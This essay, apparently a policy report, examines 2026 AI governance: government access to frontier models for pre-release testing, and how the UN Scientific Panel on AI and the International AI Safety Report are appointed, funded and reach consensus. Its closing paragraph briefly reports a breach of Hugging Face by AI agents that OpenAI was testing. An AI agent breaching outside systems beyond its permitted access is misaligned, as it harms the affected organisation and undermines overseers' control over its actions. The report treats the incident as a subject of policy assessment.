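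AISI again went without access in September, this time without any formal order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it had limited the model at first to organisations based in the United States, according to reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. Then the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report in which a senior US official said that this was the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out".

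The British government got the decision reversed within three weeks. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test the most powerful models before release. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

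That judgment seems too strong. AISI is still of some value without early access because it can test open models. By AISI's own measure, recent open models are about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without early access would therefore learn roughly what a frontier model can do, but some months late. That delay could make a warning about a new kind of attack come too late, but it probably would not matter much for drafting a law that takes two years.

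AISI lost access even though it is the best-funded body of its kind, with a budget of about £66 million a year according to reporter.gr. A paper from the University of Surrey proposes that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A government that broke such a guarantee would at least face consequences, though the June order shows how fast a government can act once it cites national security.

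In the United States, CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would give it one. It also struggles with staffing, as every such body probably does, because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to lead CAISI, then lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his links to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Governments will find it hard to replace such people if they rule them out, but hiring them means accepting the suspicion that they favour a former employer.

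### The European Commission's legal power

The European Union can compel companies to let it test their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents do not settle whether it complies or if the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

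Legally, the Commission is in a much stronger position than AISI. A developer can stop sending models to AISI, but one that wants to sell in the EU cannot lawfully refuse the Commission. Voluntary access often comes earlier, however. The Act mostly covers models already on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing before that, while AISI and CAISI often see a model before its release, when the developer can still easily change it or decide not to release it. Companies may also share more with AISI and CAISI because neither can fine them.

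A European law also cannot oblige the United States to let a model leave the country. If the June order had come after 2 August, the Commission could have demanded access to Fable 5 while the United States forbade Anthropic to give it. Anthropic would have had to break one of the two laws, and it would most likely have obeyed the United States, which can close its headquarters.

So far, European testers have negotiated access to AI models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Mythos 5.1 had been released, and ENISA had no access to it.

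## How a panel gets its mandate, members and independence

A government that cannot test a frontier model has to rely on someone else's account of it. An expert panel can provide that account, but governments will use it only if they trust the panel. Much of that trust depends on who sets the panel's task, who picks its members and who pays for the work, all of which are decided before any research begins.

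### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues concluded that scientific advice on the environment and development has more influence on decisions when its users see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically sound. It is salient if it answers a question that decision-makers face, in time to help them. It is legitimate if people with different interests and beliefs think its authors treated them fairly.

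Suppose governments want to know whether AI can help amateurs break into hospital computers. Six engineers from the leading AI companies could probably write a well-informed answer within a month, but many governments would object to company employees judging their own products. Inviting an expert from each of the UN's 193 member states and asking every government to comment would meet that objection, but the report might then take three years and describe models no longer in use.

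Cash and colleagues found that strengthening one quality usually weakens another, as it does here. But there are exceptions, such as publishing all the authors' financial interests, which would make the report more credible and legitimate without delaying it. So when a panel has a weakness, it is worth asking whether fixing it would have weakened another quality.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can compromise a panel's credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to governments. There is a similar trade-off between speed and review. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. At the rate the UN Panel cites, the length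 of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would double at least ten times in six years. The UN Panel reports every year instead, so it has less time to check its work.

### A mandate without military AI or policy advice

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked for reports that do not prescribe policy, but governments still disagree about what this rules out. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, the developing countries' bloc asked whether the first report would contain concrete recommendations, and China hoped for practical ones. India warned the Panel against prescribing policy. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise the Panel, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). This protects the Panel's credibility, but governments with the fewest specialists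 must then turn the findings into policy themselves.

The exclusion of military AI grew stricter during negotiations over the UN General Assembly resolution. One draft from June 2025 mentions the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The next draft limits the resolution itself to non-military AI, and the draft of 17 July applies that limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. Governments kept the July wording. The Panel therefore left autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse out of its first report.

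Rival states have good reason to fear each other's military AI, so a panel that cannot discuss it misses part of what divides them. Bengio pointed out in June that the Panel can still cover use by criminals and terrorists. This lets it address many of the same risks, since a model that helps a gang break into a power company could also help an army do it. It still cannot examine questions such as how far commanders rely on AI when they choose targets. But with a wider mandate, the Panel might have lost the support of some military powers. Russia, for example, told the co-chairs in June that it expected the report to deal only with non-military uses.

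### From 2,600 candidates to 40 members

Secretary-General Guterres put out an open call for candidates, and governments could also nominate people. Several UN bodies and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Guterres recommended 40, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

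The resolution required Guterres to look for outstanding expertise as well as a balance of disciplines, regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees could not serve. Members sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. Their three-year term runs until 11 February 2029.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can add up to three vice-chairs. The Secretary-General would have appointed the co-chairs under an early draft quoted in comments by the business organisation ICC (2025). The change gave the members more independence from the UN. The resolution left most of the Panel's working rules open, which Oweke attributes to governments' failure to agree on them.

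### Why the United States voted against the Panel

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote, and its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also cited sovereignty and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

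These objections concern the UN's role. In its statement, the United States did not dispute any scientific claim or criticise any member, and two of the 40 members are American. The Panel has no power to regulate anything, so the charge does not fit it well. The charge fits the Dialogue slightly better, because the resolution instructs its 2027 co-chairs to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Such understandings would not be binding, but an official who suspects that the UN will move from science to regulation could cite this instruction.

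The United States did not call for a vote when the Assembly created the Panel in August 2025. It could easily have done so. At the same meeting, it called for a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Either the American position hardened over the following six months, or the government did not think the earlier text was worth opposing.

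The vote did not stop the Panel, but the opposition may still matter because most of the companies with the best evidence on frontier models are American, and the Panel cannot compel them to share it.

### How the International AI Safety Report differs

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and was not mandated by a General Assembly resolution. Independent experts led by Bengio wrote the 2026 edition. Governments and international organisations nominated representatives to an advisory panel, whose members could comment on the text but did not control it. Bengio and colleagues write that the experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content.

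This arrangement makes it easier to recruit specialists. If the chapter on biological weapons needs three more virologists, the organisers can invite them whatever their nationality and without asking the General Assembly. The UN Panel can consult outside experts informally, but its 40 seats are fixed until 2029. But because the General Assembly created the Panel, it has a stronger claim to legitimacy.

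China backed the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, but the United States did not, although it had backed the first. Bengio confirmed this when the new edition came out in February. Within about ten days, the American government declined to support one of the two assessments and voted against the other. American researchers can still contribute to both, and officials can still read them, but a foreign government that proposes a safeguard based on either report cannot assume that Washington accepts that report as a common starting point.

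### Regional balance and specialist knowledge

A panel that chooses members partly by region may pass over stronger specialists. Eight of the UN Panel's 40 members (20%) come from African countries. Africa produces only around 2% of the world's AI research, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Two members (5%) are American, although institutions in the United States produced more than half of the notable AI models of 2025.

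Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Eight members have ties to American universities, judging by the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members*. These ties weaken the complaint that the Panel lacks people from the main centres of research. They also weaken the claim that the Panel represents every region, because a professor who has worked in New Jersey for years may know little about how a clinic in rural Senegal uses AI.

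Members who work in poorer countries have knowledge that a panel of frontier AI specialists would probably lack. The Panel's first report gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned a sentence telling a patient "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into one about intravenous insecticides. Such an error could kill someone, and an expert on the largest models might never think to look for it.

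Specialist depth is still a concern. The Panel divided its work among seven groups, one of which covers security, systems and the environment together. If each member joined only one group, the groups would average fewer than six members. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, is the only member whose UN biography mentions research on frontier AI. The biographies are short and may omit relevant work, and other members, including Bengio, plainly know the subject. But if Nickel had to leave because Meta employs him, the Panel would lose some of the knowledge it needs most.

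### Members who work for AI companies

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Besides Nickel, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Other members have founded AI companies, including Román Orús (Multiverse Computing) and Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), so counting only employees understates the panel's commercial ties.

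The same job can give a panel member both knowledge and a reason to be lenient. A researcher at Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models, is likely to know a great deal about open models, but Meta has a stake in what the Panel writes about them. The European Union (2025) resolved this for its own scientific panel on AI by requiring experts to be independent of every AI provider.

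The UN instead required candidates to declare their financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, and members must keep doing so. Ressa told the Assembly in June that the Panel also has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders cannot check how well they work.

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. The paper does not accuse anyone of bias, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC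 keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

The easiest improvement would be to publish the members' declarations, which are already written. Putting them online would not delay a report or force anyone off the Panel. To address privacy objections, the Panel could publish employers, shareholdings and research grants but leave out household finances. Tucker and colleagues also want rules on when a member must step aside. Nickel could then explain to colleagues how open models work and leave the room when they decide what to write about Meta's models.

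### How much influence governments have

Governments had some influence over who joined the Panel, because the resolution required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to their nominations. Ukraine objected to one Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, arguing that his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, could create a conflict of interest. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for what the bank calls human-centric AI, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39, and it abstained.

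Every member has promised, as a UN expert on mission, not to seek or accept instructions from any government. But an expert who works for a state-owned bank or advises a cabinet can know what the government would prefer without being told. The Panel's size is probably the better protection. Bengio told the Assembly that no member can veto the majority's view, so a government that wanted to suppress a finding would have to influence many members.

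According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel's administration and rules during the negotiations, and richer countries strongly opposed it. The early draft that ICC quoted included a separate advisory committee. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, which would have let critics register objections without changing the findings. The final resolution has no such body, so governments comment mainly at the Dialogue and at Assembly briefings, which take place at most twice a year. This makes the Panel more independent, but it removes one way for governments to feel that the report is partly theirs.

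Member states kept one strong form of control over the Panel. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its session beginning in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end. Expecting that review gives the Panel a reason to avoid offending a large bloc of states, even if nobody interferes with what it writes.

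### Donors and the secretariat

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no guaranteed budget. The resolution provides for UN staff support within existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which have to be public. For its first report, the Panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropic fund of eBay's founder. It did not give amounts. Tucker and colleagues point out that it also did not separate money from support in kind or disclose any conditions. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the work each donor paid for.

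Dependence on donors affects how the Panel works. Bengio told the Assembly that a meeting in Madrid in April had been vital to finishing the report on time, and asked governments to fund more such meetings. Without funding for the next one, the members will have to settle their hardest disagreements by video. Rich donors could also steer the Panel towards their own concerns. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that many international bodies meant to serve poorer countries still get most of their money from developed countries and a few foundations, and argues that this support should not just bring in the donors' agendas.

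Nothing in the public record suggests that a donor has influenced a finding. Tucker and colleagues recommend a common fund, so that no government's money pays for a particular output. Such a fund would be worthwhile, but some donors might give less if they could no longer choose what to support. Publishing how much each donor gives would be much easier than setting up a common fund.

A similar concern applies to the secretariat. Oweke reports that governments did not want to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy interests, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. That office still coordinates the secretariat and raises the money. Tucker and colleagues call for a clear separation between the secretariat and the scientific work. The Panel already has a partial separation, since three drafting assistants from the UN University answer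 to the Panel on the content of the report and to the university only on administrative matters. But the Panel describes no such arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, who come from UN departments and agencies, several of which work on AI policy.

The International AI Safety Report depends more heavily on one government than the UN Panel does. Its secretariat sits inside Britain's AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The staff who support the authors therefore work for an organisation whose own testing is among the subjects the report covers. This gives them technical knowledge that a UN office might lack, but a government that distrusts Britain could reasonably prefer the UN Panel's mix of donors.

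### Two reports, one Bengio

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. In June, Britain asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Ressa replied that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks and would cite it. This saved the Panel time it badly needed, but any mistake in the Safety Report could carry over into the Panel's work.

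Suppose, for illustration, that each report has a 20% chance of getting a disputed question wrong. If the authors work independently, both reports will be wrong 4% of the time. If the Panel adopts the Safety Report's answer, both will be wrong 20% of the time. The real overlap is surely between these two cases, since the Panel has 39 other members and covers many subjects that the Safety Report does not. A minister who finds the same conclusion in both should still check whether it rests on the same studies.

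Tucker and colleagues suspect that the overlap also affects the choice of topics. They argue that the Panel's first report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research of some of its most prominent members. The emphasis could equally reflect what the members as a whole consider most urgent. Bengio told the Assembly that the whole Panel had chosen the seven themes, which include children's safety, human rights and the economy. The Panel has not published how it ranked topics within those themes, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

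The two bodies differ as follows:

| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints** | The General Assembly appoints 40 members from the Secretary-General's list, and they elect two co-chairs | States at Bletchley backed Bengio as chair; 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers |
| **Who writes** | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN staff | More than 100 independent experts, led by Bengio |
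| **Who approves** | The members, without government approval | The experts under their chair; government nominees only advise |
| **Who pays** | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with UN staff support | The UK government commissions the report and hosts the secretariat |
| **What is excluded** | Military AI and policy prescriptions | AI that is not general-purpose, and specific policy recommendations |

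## How a panel turns research into agreed findings

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The estimate is based on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long human experts need for a set of software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model fails it about half the time. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, charted the results and found that this length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. The Panel reprinted the chart, but its summary gives only the range. A minister who reads the summary will probably take the range as uncertainty about a single rate, although the chart shows that the doubling sped up.

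For every sentence a panel publishes, its members decide which questions to cover, which studies to trust, how to word the result, whose objections to answer and how much confidence to express, and someone then has to approve the text.

### The IPCC's route from study to sentence

The IPCC has the most thorough procedure for making these choices. Governments approve an outline of each report before anyone writes it. Governments and organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of experts chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it.

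The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research published up to a cut-off date. Its physical science report of August 2021 covered studies that journals had accepted by 31 January of that year, and cited more than 14,000 sources. The IPCC may also use reports that no journal has reviewed. This led to a serious error in 2007, when one chapter stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, and the IPCC admitted the error only in 2010.

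Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the 2021 report received about 78,000.

The authors settle disagreements by argument rather than by vote. Where they remain unsure, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The IPCC judged it "likely" in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007, and "extremely likely", or at least 95%, in 2013. Because every team of authors uses the same definitions, readers can see how far the scientists' judgment shifted.

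Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials read. They go through it line by line, and a sentence passes only when no delegation still objects. The authors attend and can refuse any change that the science does not support, so in principle governments can remove true statements but cannot add false ones. In Berlin in April 2014, for example, delegates could not agree on charts that showed emissions by countries' income group, so they dropped the charts from the summary, though the charts stayed in the full report.

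In return, governments have accepted every sentence that stays in the summary. According to Bommasani, they should not reopen an approved summary in the UN climate negotiations. A minister can still ignore a finding, but it is awkward to call it foreign propaganda after their own delegation agreed to the wording.

### A UN report in three months

The UN Panel had no time for any of this. It first met in March 2026. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures up to May, according to the United Nations transcript. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

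Their reference list includes company web pages, a news story and many preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. The International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed either. Its authors judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. This looser rule is hard to avoid in a field that moves so fast. For example, METR published its study of task length in March 2025, but the version in peer-reviewed conference proceedings is dated 2026. The rule also leaves more to the authors' judgment, which makes outside review more important.

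The UN Panel's account of its process mentions no outside review before publication and describes the report as a foundation for consulting external experts afterwards. Two mistakes got through that a careful outside reader would probably have caught within a day. According to the main text, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes this to "over 60% of jobs", replaces 1940 with 1945 and leaves out the United States. The main text also gives 1.2% a year as economists' median forecast of what AI will add to American productivity, but a footnote gives 1.2% as the forecast for productivity growth as a whole.

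The Panel has no fixed scale for expressing confidence. It writes, for example, that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One reader could take "may" to mean a 1% chance and another a 40% chance, and both would think they agreed with the Panel.

The published rule required only a "broad consensus" to approve the report, and no member had to endorse every point. Ressa described a stricter standard at the launch when she called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The broad-consensus rule is more realistic for 40 people with six weeks to write.

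Governments did not approve the text. Bengio defended this at the launch by pointing to the political wrangling over IPCC summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. The Panel probably could not have published in July if it had needed governments' approval. A delegation might have spent days disputing the finding that 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in one country. But because no government has endorsed that finding, any of them can dismiss it later without contradicting itself.

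### What the two 2026 assessments found

The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread use, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. The UN Panel covers all three kinds. Both bodies conclude that AI is improving faster than the means of controlling it and that its use is spreading unevenly. The Safety Report puts the number of weekly users at 700 million or more, with adoption below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Five months later, the UN Panel puts the number at over a billion. Growth and differences in which products were counted may each explain some of the gap.

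They also agree that the same skills help both hackers and defenders. The Safety Report found too little data to tell which side has gained more. Both assessments emphasise AI agents. Asked at a session in February 2026 what had changed since the Safety Report's previous edition, Bengio singled out the rapid rise of agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The UN Panel calls agents a "step change" for governance, because institutions that oversee software with a person in charge of each action do not suit systems that act by themselves.

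The Safety Report cites studies in which people mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time and AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. The UN Panel adds evidence that training a model further after its initial training made it up to 51% more persuasive, and that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did.

They differ mainly in scope. The UN Panel also assesses AI built for a single task, and much of the good news it reports comes from these systems. One has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. It prevented blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified.

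The Panel also cites an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with a tutor that gave only hints and guided steps did 127% better. In a later assessment, pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the guided tutor reduced this harm. The Safety Report also cites early clinical evidence that professionals who rely heavily on AI can lose some of their own skills.

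The UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of the points they share, including the evidence dilemma and safety's dependence on developers' goodwill.

### Questions the UN Panel could not answer

The UN Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions in seven areas. It does not know whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will lead to economic growth, or how AI will affect overall employment. It cannot say how much AI raises the risk that criminals or terrorists will cause a pandemic. Researchers have no standard way to measure the energy and water an AI system uses and the waste it produces over its lifetime, and the effects of the supply chain, from mines to discarded hardware, need more study. Researchers have some evidence of how chatbots affect individuals at single points in time, but know little about how these effects accumulate in a society.

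The remaining gap, and the most awkward for a body that advises governments, is that the Panel found only limited evidence on whether governance instruments work. It counted more than 40 types, from binding laws to voluntary codes.

More time would fill some of these gaps. Bengio noted at the launch that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years, and the technology changes in the meantime. Ressa put more emphasis on access and common standards, because developers can see how people use their systems and outsiders mostly cannot.

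The economic forecasts may stay far apart even with better employment statistics. Cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. According to Bengio, economists who disagree this much usually expect different things of AI's capabilities in a few years.

### Why consensus favours caution

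Ressa told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, so the text moves towards the centre.

Climate scientists have long worried about this. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's search for agreement drew attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster, because scientists understood this too poorly to quantify it. The IPCC openly acknowledged the omission, but people remember the projected range more easily than the caveat that came with it.

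In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues suggested that the habits of good scientists, such as restraint and scepticism, push them towards less alarming predictions, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists risk ridicule if they raise a false alarm, but when they understate a danger, many of their colleagues have usually done the same.

A government that mistakes a panel's agreed minimum for its best estimate may fail to take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose 30 members of a 40-member panel put the chance of some disaster at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%. All 40 can sign the statement that the chance is at least 1%, but the average of their estimates is 5.75%. If the disaster would be 19 times as bad as a needless precaution, the rule for acting under uncertainty given earlier makes the precaution worthwhile above 5%. A government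 that used the average would therefore act, and one that used the agreed minimum would not. Averaging isn't obviously right either, since the ten may be wrong, but the government should at least know about their higher estimate.

This matters more for AI than for most subjects because, as Bommasani notes, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel with many members who study catastrophes could also have the opposite bias, which is roughly what Tucker and colleagues suspect of the UN Panel's choice of topics. The climate record does not show which effect is stronger in AI.

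There is still a good case for consensus, because without it each government can always find an AI expert it likes. A statement that scientists from China, Russia and the United States have all accepted is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. Bengio made a related point in September, when AFP asked Panel members about former AI company employees who had predicted human extinction. He warned that if one side shouts, the other can shout just as loudly, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. He wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

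A panel can report disagreement without giving up consensus if its members agree on how to describe the disagreement. The IPCC's 2021 report gives a likely range for sea level rise and says that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out. The UN Panel could do the same for AI by publishing the spread of its members' estimates, without names. The drawback would be a few embarrassing headlines about the highest estimate.

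### A proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, distinguishes collecting evidence from getting scientists to agree on it. He thinks the International AI Safety Report collects evidence well, but that nobody is building agreement. He wants the AI research community to organise its own consensus through NeurIPS, its leading conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He wrote this before the UN created its Panel, which now does some of the work of building agreement.

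His examples are narrow and practical. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which methods those are. Under President Biden, the United States required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers think such thresholds are useful, others think they measure risk poorly, and others would use them only alongside better measures.

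He proposes three cheap trials: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and a public debate with a survey before and after it. He also answers two objections. Some people think policy is outside the conference's scope, but he replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on it. Others say AI researchers are too divided, but he points out that climate scientists were too, and that people who disagree about a danger can often agree on how to measure it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some support to this last point. Its shared research priorities include tests for loss of control and secure facilities for evaluation, which people can endorse without agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

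The conference's dependence on the AI industry is a bigger problem than Bommasani acknowledges. Companies fund much of NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. But a reviewer's conflict usually concerns a rival's paper, while a threshold could determine whether an employer's main product falls under a law. Governments would also have no part in the process, so they would have little reason to feel bound by it.

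The survey is still worth doing. Field's survey of AI experts had 111 respondents, and one at NeurIPS could reach thousands. If opinions moved closer together after the debate, the UN Panel would learn which disputes came from people not having heard the other side. It would also know to stop looking for consensus on questions where opinions stayed just as far apart.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

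If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to the length of tasks that AI can complete. It uses both ends of the UN Panel's range of doubling times and the most recent figure in the Panel's report, the 4.6 months that Epoch AI measured for the period since October 2024.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 4 months |
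|---|---|---|---|
| **2 months** | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| **1 year** | 3.3 times | 6.1 times | 8 times |
| **5 years** | 380 times | 8,400 times | 33,000 times |
| **6 years** | 1,250 times | 51,000 times | 262,000 times |

AI changes so quickly that an annual report is out of date by the time the next one appears. If reports followed the IPCC's cycle of six years or more, each would describe a different technology by the time it was replaced. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, an academic project, reports every five years, which is often enough to record the field's history but too slow to give warnings. According to Smith, in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the study's 2026 panel noted that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be.

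The long extrapolations deserve little trust. If a system can handle a four-hour task today, a 1,250-fold increase would bring it to tasks that take two and a half years of full-time work, and a 262,000-fold increase to tasks that take more than five centuries. It is unclear what the second figure would mean. To check such claims, METR would need tasks that take experts years to finish. Its tasks also come from software and research engineering, and progress there may not carry over to nursing or diplomacy. Nor could a hospital or bank leave a model unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time.

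The rate can change, as it did in 2024. Shortages of energy and good data could slow it, and Bengio said in July that companies' progress might stall the following month, though he saw no evidence that it had. The rate could also rise, because developers increasingly use AI to build new AI. This uncertainty has limited bearing on how often a panel should report, because capabilities would double between annual reports even if the doubling time stretched to a year.

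The Panel's July text on hacking shows the problem on a smaller scale. It described models that had found old flaws in particular programs. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Programmers can patch a flaw like that. By 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the cryptographic weaknesses, which affect every program that relies on the same algorithm. An official working from the July text would have focused on patches when replacing the algorithms was more urgent. The Panel had not made a mistake, because the companies had kept the work secret, and faster reporting would not have helped until they disclosed it.

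### Updates, standing groups and thematic briefs

The simplest remedy is to update a report between editions. The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024, eight months before the first full one, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Two short updates followed in autumn 2025, before the second edition. The UN Panel has also promised to update its July report during the year. Updates work well for test scores and user numbers, which one person can replace in an afternoon, but less well for judgments, because 40 members have to agree again each time. The Panel could print a date beside each figure and name the ones it expects to go out of date first, so that officials know which to check before putting them in a law.

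Standing working groups would also make the judgments faster. A group that follows AI agents all year would already have read the existing studies when something happened, and could spend its time on the new evidence. The UN Panel is well placed for this because it has seven groups and its members serve until 2029, but it is short of staff. It had only three drafting assistants for the July report.

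The UN Panel published its first thematic brief, a short assessment of a single issue, on 21 September 2026. In July it had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects, but it instead chose the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had disclosed the breach about two months before the brief came out. At the growth rates the Panel gives, the length of tasks that AI can complete increases by 20% to 40% in two months, so a brief produced that quickly is still reasonably current.

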